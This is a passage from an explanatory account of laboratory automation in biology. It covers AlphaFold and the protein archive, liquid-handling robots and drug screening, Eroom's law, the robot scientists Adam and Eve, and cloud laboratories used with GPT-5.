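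This changed how the initiative's structures should be valued. A model can learn how sequences fold without data on what the proteins do, so a structure with no known function is as useful for training as any other. An unfamiliar structure is probably more useful than the hundredth version of a well-known enzyme. Petsko had rejected the idea that enough structures would let scientists model every sequence, but AlphaFold came much closer to doing so than he expected.

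It is hard to say how much credit the initiative deserves. Its 7,000 to 9,400 structures were only 4% to 6% of the 170,000, but it contributed about 40% of the novel ones in the seven years to 2008. Michalska and Joachimiak credit programmes of this kind with greatly improving the predictions in 2020, though Joachimiak ran one of the centres. Ordinary laboratories, working for their own reasons, produced most of the archive over five decades.

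### What prediction still needs from experiments

Biologists can now often look up the general shape of a single, fairly rigid protein instead of spending months on an experiment. *AlphaFold Models of Small Proteins Rival the Accuracy of Solution NMR Structures* compared AlphaFold's predictions with data from nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR), which measures proteins in solution. In about half of the cases that also had a crystal structure, AlphaFold's model fitted the NMR data slightly better than the crystal structure did. Some of those crystal structures were probably in AlphaFold's training data.

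Scientists still submitted a record 20,975 experimental structures to the archive in 2025. Predictions have made some of these easier to obtain, because a crystallographer can use a prediction as the starting model for molecular replacement instead of labeling the protein with selenium. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* reported both this use and the use of predictions to interpret cryo-EM maps.

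The remaining gaps are much like those the panel listed in 2007. *Exploring the Power of Machine Learning in Analysing Protein–Protein Sequences* (2026) lists protein movement, flexibility, and the chemical changes that cells make to proteins after producing them. Newer programs such as AlphaFold 3 also predict how proteins bind to each other and to drugs, but *Using generative AI to transform peptide hits into small molecule leads* (2026) still calls experimental structures the gold standard for starting drug design. AlphaFold 2 learned to predict the structure most likely to appear in the archive, so for a protein with two forms, such as Gleevec's target, it may predict the wrong one.

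CASP therefore now concentrates on problems where deep learning is not yet good enough, which makes suitable test proteins harder to find, according to RCSB PDB (2026). The proteins that deep learning predicts well were also the easiest to study with automated pipelines, so the experiments that matter most now tend to be those the pipelines handled worst.

### Which other fields could do the same

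Protein structures were unusually good data for a model. Every laboratory reported the same kind of result, a list of atoms and their positions. Journals and funders came to require scientists to deposit it in one public archive in a standard format. A new experiment could then show whether a prediction was right.

Few fields meet all these conditions, as this rough comparison suggests:

| Field | Standard data | Shared archive | Checkable target |
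| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Protein structures | Yes | Yes | Yes, a new structure |
| Weather | Yes | Yes | Yes, within days |
| Effects of drug-like molecules | Partly, since tests differ | Yes | Only for one test at a time |
| Recipes for new materials | No | Partly | Yes, but someone must make the material |
| Behaviour of living cells | Partly | Yes, for some measurements | Depends on the question |

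The number of records is an imperfect measure of an archive's usefulness. ChEMBL holds nearly 3 million molecules with biological effects, according to *The (r)evolution of chemical space and molecular modeling*, whereas only about 0.1% of known proteins have a solved structure. But two laboratories can test the same molecule in different cells and get different results, both correct. A protein's structure also depends on conditions, though usually much less.

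Cost is another obstacle. At $100,000 each, roughly the panel's estimate, 170,000 structures would cost $17 billion. A field without such an archive would need much cheaper experiments to build one quickly. Automated laboratories could help if they all measured the same thing in the same way.

They would also have to choose experiments differently. A self-driving laboratory searching for the best dye collects most of its data on dyes similar to it, which is efficient for the chemist but leaves little data for training a model on other dyes. The initiative deliberately chose unfamiliar proteins and kept records of many that failed. The panel found those records incomplete, especially for the failures, which would be needed to train a model to predict which proteins will not crystallise.

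## Liquid-handling robots and mass drug screening

The genome and protein centres relied on liquid handlers to measure out samples and reagents. Drug companies have used these machines on the largest scale, for high-throughput screening, which tests a large collection of chemicals, usually one per well, to find those that affect a chosen protein or cell. Screening became thousands of times faster after the early 1980s, but the number of new drugs per dollar of research kept falling for decades.

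### Pipettes, pumps and sound

Most liquid-handling robots work like a hand pipette, by air displacement. A piston slides up inside a sealed chamber, the pressure drops, and liquid rises into a plastic tip. When the piston slides back, it pushes the liquid out. A robot can do this with 96 or 384 tips at once.

A pipette's average dose can be wrong, or its doses can vary from one to the next. A robot in *Towards standardized automated immunomonitoring* had an average error of 1.0% with fixed tips and 1.6% with disposable ones when dispensing 100 microlitres (a tenth of a millilitre). Smaller volumes are harder to dispense accurately. In *Development and evaluation of the automated multipurpose molecular testing system PCRpack*, a Tecan robot's average error rose from 2.3% at 9 microlitres to 6.6% at 3, and the variation between doses rose from 4.9% to 10.2%. *Unlocking the efficiency of genomics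 laboratories with robotic liquid-handling* explains that this is partly because liquid sticks to surfaces and gravity alone cannot pull such small amounts off.

Bulk dispensing suits a liquid that every well needs, such as a suspension of cells. A pump pushes the liquid from one bottle through a row of nozzles while the plate moves underneath. This is quick because the machine doesn't have to go back for more liquid or change tips, but it is unsuitable for giving each well a different chemical. Some dispensers use fast valves to shoot out tiny drops, like an inkjet printer. Although their nozzles don't touch the plate, they touch the liquid, so a viscous sample can clog them or contaminate the next sample, according to *Nanolitre-scale crystallization using acoustic liquid-transfer technology*.

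An acoustic dispenser moves liquid with sound, without touching it. A pulse sent up through the bottom of a well makes a droplet jump from the surface into a second plate, which hangs upside down above the first, and surface tension holds the droplet there. *Smart DNA Fabrication Using Sound Waves* reports that the Echo, a widely used machine, makes droplets of 2.5 or 25 nanolitres with little variation between them. The Echo can deliver 200 nanolitres by firing eight of the larger droplets. It can move liquid from any well to any other, and it uses no tips. But it can't wash or stir, so it doesn't replace the other machines. *Resource-efficient Strand-seq library preparation in microliter volumes* describes a recent method for preparing DNA in which sound delivers the reagents but the two cleaning steps still need pipettes.

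### What goes wrong

Viscous liquids flow slowly and cling to plastic. The air between the piston and the liquid also acts as a spring, so a tip can leave the liquid before the full dose has entered it. Laboratories can slow the robot down or use positive displacement, in which the piston touches the liquid. A well-adjusted robot may still be more accurate than a person. In the PCRpack work, which used viscous samples for coronavirus tests, the robot kept its average error within 3%, while manual pipetting was about 6% off for some liquids. However, manual doses of the sample varied by 1.2%, compared with 4.5% for the robot. The robot reused tips to save plastic, and liquid left from one transfer may have affected the next.

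Precipitation is harder to notice. Drug companies usually store their chemicals in DMSO, a solvent that mixes with water. A compound that dissolves well in DMSO may form solid particles when added to the watery contents of a well. The cells then get less than the recorded dose, and the compound can look inactive without having been properly tested.

Evaporation affects the wells at a plate's edges and corners most. Peter O'Brien of University College Dublin found that corner wells lost about half their liquid in a warm incubator, according to American Laboratory's *Automated Assays and More at SLAS 2013 and HCA 2013*. In one study of kidney cells, cell counts were 46% lower at the edges and 72% lower at the corners. Leaving the outer wells empty would waste 36 of the wells on a 96-well plate, more than a third.

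Machines also lose accuracy as seals wear or nozzles partly block, and the dose changes too gradually to notice from one plate to the next. *A standard operating procedure for assessing liquid handler performance in high-throughput screening* therefore includes a routine daily test, which has also caught programming mistakes. All these errors matter more in smaller wells. Losing one microlitre removes 2.5% of the liquid in a 40-microlitre assay but 20% in a 5-microlitre one.

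### The standard plate

Gyula Takatsy, a Hungarian influenza researcher, made the first microplate in 1950, a plexiglass plate with 72 wells. A 96-well version followed in 1955. This history comes from *Microplate Selection and Recommended Practices in High-throughput Screening and Quantitative Biology* in the Assay Guidance Manual, a handbook for drug-discovery laboratories. By the 1990s, many companies were making plates and robots, and in 1998 a professional society of screening scientists began turning the plates' common dimensions into a formal standard.

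The standard fixes the plate's outer dimensions and the positions of its wells. Most laboratory robots, like the arm in the vial example, move to recorded positions, so the standard lets one company's arm carry another company's plate to a third company's reader. The wells are 9 mm apart in a 96-well plate, 4.5 mm in a 384-well plate and 2.25 mm in a 1,536-well plate, so a head with 96 tips can fill a 384-well plate in four passes. The robot scientist Eve and the cloud laboratory of Ginkgo Bioworks, an American biotechnology company, also use microplates.

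A microplate that fits the robot can still spoil the experiment. A 2019 search found about 700 types of microplate from 26 suppliers. Some lids do not work with some robots. The shade of white plastic can affect light measurements, and a manufacturer may change its raw material without telling customers.

Plates are sometimes the largest item in a screening budget. A 1,536-well plate with a collagen coating, which helps cells to stick, costs about $50, or 3 cents a well. A million compounds would fill about 650 such plates and cost roughly $33,000. Using smaller volumes can save more on other materials than on plates. A million tests need 40 litres of cells and growth medium at 40 microlitres each, but 5 litres at 5 microlitres each. The US government's screening centre, NCGC, used 4 to 6 microlitres for tests on cells, according to its *HTS Assay Guidance Criteria*.

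### A screening line at work

A screening laboratory keeps its chemicals in compound plates, which it uses again and again, and runs the tests in assay plates, which it throws away. *High-throughput drug library screening identifies colchicine as a thyroid cancer inhibitor* describes a fairly small screen in Toronto of about 5,200 compounds, many of them approved drugs. It went as follows:

1. The laboratory put cells into 384-well plates, in 40 microlitres of liquid per well.
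2. The next day, a robot used fine pins to carry 200 nanolitres of each compound into its own well, which diluted the compound 200-fold. Some wells got only DMSO, for comparison.
3. The plates stood for 48 hours while the compounds acted.
4. A liquid handler added a dye that responds to living cells.
5. Four hours later, a plate reader measured the signal from each well.

The compounds needed at least 14 plates. The procedure took about three days, nearly all of it spent waiting for the cells, so faster robots would have raised throughput but hardly changed latency.

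In a larger line, an arm carries plates between the dispensers, incubator and reader. Reading can be a bottleneck when the reader measures one well at a time. One reader, designed for screening, photographs the whole plate at once, which cuts the reading time from minutes to seconds, according to the Assay Guidance Manual's *Basics of Assay Equipment and Instrumentation for High Throughput Screening*.

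Before a screen starts, the laboratory checks that the test can tell an active compound from an inactive one. A common measure is the Z′-factor:

Z′ = 1 − 3 × (spread of positive controls + spread of negative controls) ÷ difference between their averages

If wells with healthy cells average 100 units and wells with dead cells average 20, each with a standard deviation of 4, then Z′ is 1 − 3 × (4 + 4) ÷ (100 − 20), or 0.7. Laboratories usually want at least 0.5. A high score shows that the test clearly distinguishes healthy cells from dead ones, but it doesn't show whether a compound that kills these cells in plastic wells would help a patient.

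### From a few dozen tests a week to 100,000 a day

Until the 1980s, a single facility could screen 10 to 100 compounds a week, according to Lab Manager's *Evolution of Ultra-High-Throughput Screening*. In 1986, Pfizer staff who had been testing fermentation broths for useful natural substances began filling their 96-well plates with synthetic compounds instead. They screened 800 compounds a week at first and 7,200 by 1989, according to *Origin and evolution of high throughput screening* (2007), a history of the company's programme. *From Ocean to Medicine* puts the modern rate at 100,000 to a million compounds a day, which over a five-day week is at least 5,000 times the highest rate from before the 1980s.

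Most large drug companies that screen have collections of 0.5 to 4 million compounds, according to *High-throughput screening of nanoparticles in drug delivery*. At 100,000 a day, a line could test such a collection in 5 to 40 days. But screening only finds starting points, called hits. Chemists then have to make and test variants to find ones that are stronger, safer and better absorbed, and these tests were slower to automate. In 1996, Pfizer could check only 90 compounds a week for properties such as how quickly liver enzymes break them down.

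### Fewer drugs per dollar

In 2012, Jack Scannell and colleagues reported that the number of new drugs approved per billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, had halved about every nine years since 1950. They called this Eroom's law, spelling "Moore" backwards, because Moore's law describes computing getting steadily cheaper. In a later essay for the OECD, *Eroom’s Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D*, Scannell puts the total fall by 2010 at roughly a hundredfold.

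Screening robots cannot have started this decline. If productivity halved at a steady rate, it had already fallen 16-fold by 1986, when Pfizer's programme began, and it fell about sixfold more by 2010, during the years when screening grew fastest. Other drug discovery tools also improved. *When Quality Beats Quantity* (Scannell and Bosley, 2016) cites estimates that the number of compounds a chemist could make in a year rose perhaps 800-fold over the 1980s and 1990s, and that the cost of screening fell tenfold from the mid-1990s. If the number of compounds tested had been the main constraint, drugs should have become cheaper to find.

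### Predictive validity

Scannell and Bosley's explanation centres on predictive validity, which is how well a laboratory test's result correlates with the outcome that matters, usually a drug's success in patients. They argue that a small loss of predictive validity can cancel out an enormous gain in speed.

A simplified version of their model shows why. Give every compound a test score and a true quality, both measured in standard deviations above or below the average compound, and let r be the correlation between them. If both follow a bell curve, then:

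true quality = r × test score + noise

The noise averages zero, so the top-scoring compound's expected true quality is r times its score. The best of 1,000 random scores averages 3.24, and the best of 100,000 averages 4.38. The table gives the expected true quality of the top-scoring compound.

| Correlation (r) | 1,000 tests | 10,000 tests | 100,000 tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 0.97 | 1.16 | 1.31 |
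| 0.5 | 1.62 | 1.93 | 2.19 |
| 0.7 | 2.27 | 2.70 | 3.07 |
| 0.9 | 2.92 | 3.47 | 3.94 |

At r = 0.5, testing 100,000 compounds instead of 1,000 raises the expected quality from 1.62 to 2.19. Raising r to about 0.68 would do the same with the original 1,000 compounds. Even raising r from 0.5 to 0.6 helps about as much as testing twelve times as many compounds. Extra tests also help more when the test is good. Going from 1,000 to 100,000 compounds adds 1.02 at r = 0.9 but only 0.34 at r = 0.3, because a bad test mostly finds compounds that score well for reasons other than their quality.

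Scannell and Bosley ask the more practical question of what share of the compounds that pass the tests would go on to succeed. Over much of the range they studied, raising the correlation by 0.1 improved that share more than testing ten times as many compounds. They also found that several mediocre tests are a poor substitute for one good one. In one example, where a tenth of all compounds are good enough, a single test with a correlation of 0.9 finds one success for every 14 compounds tested. Three tests in a row, each with a correlation of 0.6, find one for every 70, and a larger share of the compounds that pass them later fail.

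These results assume that the quality of compounds follows a bell curve. If a few compounds were vastly better than the rest, screening more of them might help more than the table suggests. Scannell and Bosley tried other distributions and often got similar results. A bigger practical problem is that a company can buy a faster robot but not a test known to have a correlation of 0.68. Measuring r properly would mean giving patients large numbers of compounds, including many that the test had rejected, so in practice people have to guess it.

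The model shows how much predictive validity matters, but it does not show that validity fell. Scannell and Bosley offer a plausible history of how it could have fallen. Some early tests were good, as with infected animals, which were a good guide to which antibiotics would work in people. Good tests lead to good drugs, which make further research on the same disease less profitable. Companies then moved on to diseases such as advanced Alzheimer's, where the laboratory models are poor and remain in use because nothing better exists. Researchers in the mid-twentieth century also tried far fewer compounds but often observed their effects in patients early on. This kind of testing was slow and, by modern standards, often unethical, but it had high validity.

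The same reasoning suggests that automation should help more in some fields than in others. A chemist trying to make more dye can measure the yield directly, so r is close to 1 and nearly every extra experiment is useful. When a self-driving laboratory optimises a drug against a poor cell model, the extra speed helps it find compounds that work in the model but may not work in patients.

### Other causes, and a partial recovery

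Falling predictive validity is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Scannell now gives perhaps the greatest weight to cheap generic drugs. They have grown from about a third of American prescriptions in 1994 to over 90% today, and a new drug has to be better than an old one that may cost a tenth as much. This can make research less productive even if scientists are as good as ever at finding drugs.

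Clinical trials have also become much more expensive. *AI Versus Eroom's Law*, an essay by a biotech investor in The Century of Biology, argues that this is the main cause of the decline. It cites a 2024 report for the US health department in which clinical trials account for about 68% of direct spending on a new drug and non-clinical research for only 7%. A co-founder of the drug company Regeneron has said that a trial can now cost $500,000 per patient, up from $10,000 in the company's early days.

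But the cost of trials per approved drug depends heavily on how many drugs fail. Only about 10% of the drugs that enter trials win approval, according to *Integration of microphysiological systems with computational and digital twin modeling*. If better laboratory tests raised that to 20%, companies would need to test five drugs in trials for each approval instead of ten. The 7% spent before trials therefore affects much of the remaining cost.

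The decline appears to have stopped around 2010. The US had been approving 20 to 30 drugs a year, and that number has roughly doubled since, although Scannell calls the recovery in productivity modest, and each new drug is for fewer patients. Scannell attributes part of the recovery to genetics. When a single faulty gene causes a rare disease, researchers can build a laboratory model with the same fault and identify the patients who have it, so the model predicts well. According to the investor's essay, drugs whose mechanism has genetic support are two to three times as likely to succeed. Cheap DNA sequencing probably helped by improving the choice of what to test.

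High-throughput screening has clearly been useful, although some of the drugs it led to might have been found in other ways. According to the nanoparticle review, it supplied the starting compound for 19 of 58 drugs approved between 1991 and 2008 for which that compound was known. By 1992, it was supplying hits for about 40% of Pfizer's discovery projects, and the HIV drug maraviroc later began as a screening hit. But the evidence gives reason to doubt that even faster screening would produce proportionally more drugs.

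Companies have weak reasons to invest in better models. Once a model has led to a drug that works in patients, competitors can pursue the same mechanism without having paid for the model, whereas a patent protects a new molecule. Scannell and Bosley recommend public studies that run standard sets of known drugs through many laboratory tests and compare the results with what happened in people. Liquid handlers are well suited to this work. The thousand or so approved drugs would fit on three 384-well plates. But this approach can't calibrate tests for diseases that have no effective drugs, which are the diseases that most need better tests.

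## Adam and Eve, the first robot scientists

In the early 2000s, Ross King's group at Aberystwyth, in Wales, connected liquid handlers and microplates like those used in drug screening to software that formed hypotheses, chose experiments to test them and learned from the results. They called this a robot scientist. The group built Adam to study yeast genes and Eve to look for drugs, and in 2026 it reported using Eve with language models.

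### A first loop with a known answer

The group's first system had no name and worked on a problem the group had already solved. Baker's yeast makes three of its amino acids through about ten chemical reactions, each of which depends on an enzyme. The software had to work out which gene encodes which enzyme. Biologists have collections of strains that each lack one of the yeast's roughly 6,000 genes. If a strain grows on a basic medium only after someone adds a certain chemical, the missing gene probably helps the cell make that chemical.

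*The Robot Scientist Project* (King, Young and colleagues, 2005) explains how the software reasoned. Its model was a logic program containing the reactions that turn one chemical into another. The model predicted that a strain would grow if working reactions led from the nutrients to all three amino acids. To form a hypothesis, the software reasoned backwards. For example, a cell must be able to make the amino acid tryptophan to grow, so if a strain with a missing gene does not grow, perhaps that gene encodes an enzyme needed to make tryptophan. This reasoning, called abduction, can be wrong because the strain may have failed to grow for another reason, so the hypothesis needs to be tested by experiment.

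The software chose experiments by looking for the series with the lowest expected cost of eliminating all but one hypothesis. Suppose there are four equally likely hypotheses about a gene's function. If two of them predict growth on a certain medium and two do not, either result eliminates two hypotheses. If all four predict growth, the experiment is unlikely to eliminate any, however cheap it is.

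This strategy cost a third as much as always picking the cheapest experiment and a hundredth as much as picking at random, according to *Functional genomic hypothesis generation and experimentation by a robot scientist* (2004). The strategy also did as well as the best people tested. But a technician still carried plates to and from the incubator, and the growth readings were about 25% noise, mostly because of contamination.

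### Adam and the missing genes

The group commissioned Adam at the end of 2005 for a planned £450,000. Adam needed nobody to carry plates. It had a freezer full of yeast strains, three liquid handlers, three incubators, two plate readers and three robot arms, and could start more than 1,000 experiments a day. To show that Adam could run the whole cycle, the group had it repeat the 2004 task, and the results were slightly better than in 2004.

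The group then used Adam to study orphan enzymes, which yeast appears to have but for which biologists had not found the gene. This required a model of nearly all known yeast metabolism, with about 1,200 genes and 800 chemicals. Purely logical reasoning was too slow for a model of this size, so the group switched to comparing gene sequences, as biologists do when they label a new genome. The paper's *Supporting Online Material* gives the procedure, which the software carried out roughly as follows:

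1. Find a reaction in the model that has no known gene and whose loss should affect growth.
2. Look up the genes that encode the enzyme in other organisms.
3. Search the yeast genome for similar genes. Each match is a hypothesis.
4. Choose chemicals that are within two reactions of the enzyme and that the laboratory has in stock.
5. Grow normal yeast and the strain without the gene, each with and without one of the chemicals.

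Each test filled a 96-well plate, with 24 wells for each of the four combinations. If the hypothesis was right, the chemical should change the growth of the two strains differently. The expected differences were small, partly because yeast often has a second gene that does a similar job. Of the 20 genes that Adam tested, 14 had a close relative elsewhere in the genome. Adam therefore measured each well at least every half hour, and its software spread the combinations across the plate so that conditions at the edges would not bias the result. The group considered this layout impractical to pipette by hand.

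King, Rowland and colleagues (2009), in *The Automation of Science*, report 20 hypotheses about 13 enzymes, with these outcomes:

| Outcome | Hypotheses |
| --- | --- |
| New, and supported by the growth tests | 12 |
| Already established by earlier research | 6 |
| Probably wrong | 1 |
| Growth difference too weak to count | 1 |

The six known genes were on the list because Adam's database was incomplete. They turned out to be a useful check of the method, since the growth tests clearly supported five of them.

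Growth is only indirect evidence of what a gene does, so the researchers checked one case by hand. They tested genes for an enzyme that fungi use to make the amino acid lysine. Biologists had studied the enzyme since the 1950s without settling which genes encode it. Adam's database contained one gene for it, from the rat, and the software found three similar genes in yeast. The researchers purified the proteins from all three and found that each could carry out the enzyme's reaction. One of the three was among the six known genes, so the check directly tested only two of the 12 new findings. One of those two had the weakest growth evidence of the 12, which is some reason to trust the others.

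The probable mistake, however, had some of the strongest evidence from growth tests. Adam's software concluded that a gene called BCY1 encodes an enzyme that breaks down the amino acid glutamine, and all 11 chemicals it tried affected the mutant strain as predicted. Earlier experiments had shown that BCY1 helps to control other enzymes, which alone may explain the growth results. The gene could have both functions. But Adam's model did not include enzyme regulation, so the software could not generate the alternative explanation, and repeating the tests would only have strengthened the support it calculated for its original conclusion.

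King, Rowland and colleagues described Adam's discoveries as "modest" but not trivial, which seems fair. They also called its hardware and software "brittle". Adam could run for a few days by itself, but they advised keeping a technician nearby.

### Eve and the choice of compounds

Eve, which the group commissioned in 2009, was meant to avoid testing every compound in a collection. *Cheaper faster drug development validated by the repositioning of drugs* (Williams, Bilsland and colleagues, 2015) describes using Eve to look for drugs against malaria and other tropical diseases.

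People first engineered the tests by replacing one of yeast's enzymes with the parasite's version in some strains and with the human version in another. Eve grew the strains together in each well, and fluorescent proteins showed how each one was growing. A promising compound slows the growth of the strains with the parasite's enzyme but not the one with the human enzyme. Each test took about one person-month to develop and cost about $15,000.

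Eve then worked in three stages. It first screened a random part of the collection and then retested the hits at several doses. Finally, its software fitted a statistical model that predicted a compound's activity from the chains of atoms in it. The software used this model to choose more compounds with high predicted activity and high uncertainty, much as in the dye example. Eve could not make new compounds, so it picked from those it had not yet tested.

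In the physical trial, Eve screened 4,800 of its 14,400 compounds and then ran three rounds of 96 chosen ones. People still had to start some of the programs between stages. Judging whether the method saved money would have taken thousands of rounds, so the group simulated them, using results from an earlier screen of the whole collection. It calculated:

net benefit = cost saved on untested compounds − value of missed hits − cost of the extra rounds

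In Williams and colleagues' example, for an enzyme from a malaria parasite, testing between a third and a half of the collection was best. The method paid off under most of the costs they tried, especially when tests were fast and compounds were expensive relative to the value of a hit. They expect larger savings from larger collections if hits are as common in them.

The savings are mainly in compounds and materials. Eve can screen more than 10,000 compounds a day, so skipping even two-thirds of the collection would save less than a day.

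The paper's main drug finding did not use the learned model. Eve screened all of a separate collection of about 1,600 approved drugs, because the group thought it too small for selective screening. One hit was TNP-470, which researchers had investigated as a cancer drug. In follow-up tests on the enzymes, blocking the human version took over 1,000 times as much TNP-470 as blocking the malaria parasite's. The result is potentially useful, but it concerns one enzyme, and whether the compound would help a patient depends on how well the yeast test predicts effects in patients.

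### The 2026 system

King's group has continued to work on yeast. In *Closed-loop cycles of experiment design, execution, and learning* (2019), Coutant, Roper and colleagues improved a computer model of the organism through repeated cycles. *Genesis* (2024) describes another platform for studying how the parts of a cell work together.

On 30 September 2026, Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, where King is a professor, announced an "AI scientist" that combines Eve with language models and automated reasoning. A team member quoted in *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries* (Wik, 2026) says the system "actively generates new scientific knowledge". Brunnsåker, Gower and colleagues (2026) present the evidence in *Agentic AI integrated with scientific knowledge*.

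Language models have also directed experiments in a commercial laboratory, but here the main hypotheses came from older methods. The group collected about 60,000 facts about yeast in a database, and a logic program searched it for patterns, such as a set of mutants sensitive to lithium. A statistical model then linked these patterns to amino acid levels in thousands of mutants. For example, if the lithium-sensitive mutants tended to have little arginine, adding arginine might protect yeast from lithium. These methods produced 1,933 hypotheses.

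GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, turned the selected hypotheses into experiments. One copy wrote several plans, a second chose the best, and a third converted that plan into instructions that software could check. Robots then prepared the plates, and a plate reader tracked the yeast's growth for 20 hours. A mass spectrometer, which identifies molecules largely by their mass, measured what had built up inside the cells.

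The group evaluated nine hypotheses. Each predicted how adding a nutrient would affect yeast under a particular stress:

| Nutrient and stress | Predicted effect on growth | Observed effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Arginine, caffeine | Worse | Worse |
| Glutamate, spermine | Worse | Worse |
| Glutamate, formic acid | Worse | Better |
| Glutamine, acetic acid | Better | Worse |
| Lysine, concentrated sugar | Worse | Better |
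| Arginine, lithium | Better | No clear effect |
| Proline, lactic acid | Better | No clear effect |
| Aminoadipate, formic acid | Better | Better |
| Proline, formic acid | Worse | No clear effect |

Three predictions were right, three got the direction of the effect wrong, and three tests showed no clear effect. Random guessing would be expected to do as well on the six with an effect, although six is too few to say much about the method. The last hypothesis needed no new experiment because the database already held the relevant results.

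Only the arginine and caffeine prediction held up in every respect. Caffeine alone cut growth by about 53%, and each added millimole per litre of arginine cut it by a further 19% beyond their separate effects. Arginine also built up in the cells, as predicted. Alanine, the comparison amino acid, also made caffeine more harmful, but less than arginine did. In the spermine experiment, glutamate did not build up, so some other molecule may be responsible.

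The aminoadipate result is the best example of a closed loop. After the prediction about glutamate and formic acid failed, the software analysed the chemicals in the yeast cells from that experiment and ranked them by how well they predicted growth. Aminoadipate was the highest-ranked chemical the laboratory had in stock. Adding it partly protected the yeast from formic acid, but the effect is harder to interpret because both substances are very toxic by themselves.

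People prepared stock solutions and reference samples, sometimes moved plates, carried files between unconnected computers, and reviewed each plan for safety. Brunnsåker and colleagues say the system needed no intellectual input beyond setting its scope and limits. King told Wik that human scientists remain essential for setting priorities and judging what results mean more broadly.

### Why yeast suited the method, and why few others copied it

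Yeast is an unusually good subject for formal hypotheses. For an orphan enzyme, the model already included the reaction and lacked only the gene for the enzyme. A strain without the suspected gene was usually available, and growth is easy to measure because a plate reader just records how cloudy each well is.

Many open questions about yeast are less well defined. *High-throughput metabolomics for the design and validation of a diauxic shift model* estimates that about 20% of yeast proteins remain poorly characterised, and Adam's method could suggest a function only for a gene that resembled a known enzyme. Bjurström used Eve to study a gene that seems to control other genes in *Investigating uncharacterised genes in Saccharomyces cerevisiae using robot scientists*. This required measuring gene activity and many chemicals in the cell, as well as growth. Other organisms are usually even harder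 to study because biologists know less about them and have fewer ready-made mutants.

Cost probably discouraged other laboratories from copying Adam. *Towards Robot Scientists for autonomous scientific discovery* (Sparkes, Aubrey and colleagues, 2010) states that its authors did not yet consider the robots cost-effective compared with human scientists. A biologist could have proposed Adam's 20 candidate genes with standard search tools, but would have struggled to measure such small differences in growth by hand, so a laboratory could get much of the benefit by buying the robots and leaving the hypotheses to people. *Improving Reproducibility in Synthetic Biology* notes that Adam's hardware resembles a biofoundry, an automated facility for engineering organisms, but that biofoundries and cloud laboratories carry out instructions from people.

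Eve's approach was easier to reuse, because choosing compounds by predicted activity and uncertainty requires a measurable goal but not a logical model of the whole field. King considers Eve the main ancestor of today's self-driving laboratories. That may give Eve too much credit, since the Japanese system of 1988 had already closed the loop.

Language models could make Adam's approach easier to copy. Brunnsåker and colleagues say that GPT-4o let them build their system quickly, whereas writing rules for the same steps would have taken time and expert work. But they evaluated fewer than 0.5% of their 1,933 hypotheses and describe experiments as costly.

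## Cloud laboratories and the GPT-5 protein synthesis experiment

A cloud laboratory is an automated laboratory that people or computer programs control by sending instructions over a network. Customers do not have to buy the instruments or live near them. In February 2026, OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks reported that they had connected the language model GPT-5 to Ginkgo's cloud laboratory in Boston and spent six months looking for a cheaper way to make a protein. The group that connected GPT-4o to Eve had evaluated nine hypotheses. GPT-5 and Ginkgo's robots tested over 36,000 mixtures, although people still did a great deal of the work.

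### From an order to a schedule

Tradeline's *Carnegie Mellon to Open First-Ever Academic Cloud Lab* (2023) describes how customers use one such laboratory. They write code that instructs the robots and drop off or mail their samples, and technicians oversee the machines. Details differ between laboratories, but an order goes through roughly these stages:

1. The customer specifies what goes into each well, how long to incubate it and what to measure.
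2. Software rejects orders that the machines cannot carry out, such as one that would overfill a well.
3. Software turns the order into a protocol, which lists the steps for each instrument.
4. A scheduler finds time for each step around the other customers' experiments.
5. Staff load the chemicals and empty plates.
6. Robot arms carry the plates between instruments, and software returns the measurements.

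Ginkgo puts each instrument on its own cart, with a robot arm and a piece of track that carries microplates to the next cart. Its control software, Catalyst, runs many protocols at once on the same set of carts. *Scientists in 'autonomous laboratories' are starting to outsource work to robots* (Riddle, 2026) describes a large screen above the track that shows a colour-coded schedule of each robot's tasks. The cart design is meant to make the laboratory easy to extend. In October 2026, Araceli Biosciences (2026) announced the addition of its cell-imaging instrument to Nebula, Ginkgo's Boston laboratory.

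Sharing machines can affect the results as well as the waiting time. If the plate reader is busy when a plate is due to leave the incubator, the reaction keeps running. In the GPT-5 experiment, incubations planned for 20 hours sometimes lasted up to 30 because the laboratory was busy with other work. Some plates went into a different incubator, which shook them for six hours instead.

### Emerald, Strateos and Ginkgo

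Two Carnegie Mellon graduates founded Emerald Cloud Lab, whose software took $100 million and 10 years to develop, according to Carnegie Mellon University. Emerald's customers were drug and biotechnology companies, which it did not name. In 2021, the university planned to open its own laboratory on Emerald's platform by the summer of 2022. The laboratory was to have about 200 types of machine and a budget of $40 million, as Castellanos (2021) reported in the Wall Street Journal. It opened in 2024, and TribLive puts its cost at $50 million. Emerald planned to cut 30 jobs, close its San Francisco offices and move some operations to Texas, according to Becker's Hospital Review. The company blamed a lack of suitable buildings.

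Carnegie Mellon University's laboratory is now called the AI Science Foundry. *Carnegie Mellon's AI Science Foundry Selected by NSF* reports more than 80 robotically controlled instruments across two cloud laboratories. According to the university, a sponsor can fund five student projects, two semesters of classes, or the integration of a new piece of equipment for $100,000. Researchers still work in the building. One doctoral student told TribLive that he can give his cell-culture robot a task on Friday afternoon and find the analyses complete on Monday. Although the laboratory has many shared instruments, he needed to build an almost entirely custom-made robot for his own procedure.

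Laboratory Equipment's *Women in Science* reported an early claim that the technology had reproduced three years of research in two weeks, which would be nearly 80 times as fast. But people who repeat old research already know which experiments worked, and much of the original three years may have gone into finding that out.

Strateos, formerly Transcriptic, ran a cloud laboratory in San Diego for the drug company Eli Lilly. When it launched in 2020, Lilly announced that scientists would control their experiments through a web page. Four years later, Lilly sold most of the laboratory to Arctoris, a contract research company, which moved the machines to Oxford, according to Fierce Biotech's *Eli Lilly sells Life Sciences Studio lab to Arctoris*. Another company bought the chemistry equipment, according to Arctoris (2024).

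Ginkgo spent most of its history engineering cells for customers. Ginkgo Bioworks (2025) told investors that its first objective for 2026 was to sell automated laboratories that customers run themselves, and its second was to expand its own laboratory in Boston. Chowdhry reports one such sale in *Ginkgo Bioworks To Build Autonomous Lab At Novo's New U.S. R&D Site*. The buyer, Novo, is a drug company that used to pay Ginkgo to do research for it. Ginkgo Bioworks (2026) also reported contracts for laboratories at four universities. In the same statement, it reported revenue of $20 million for the second quarter of 2026, 48% less than a year earlier, and attributed the fall mainly to ending older programmes.

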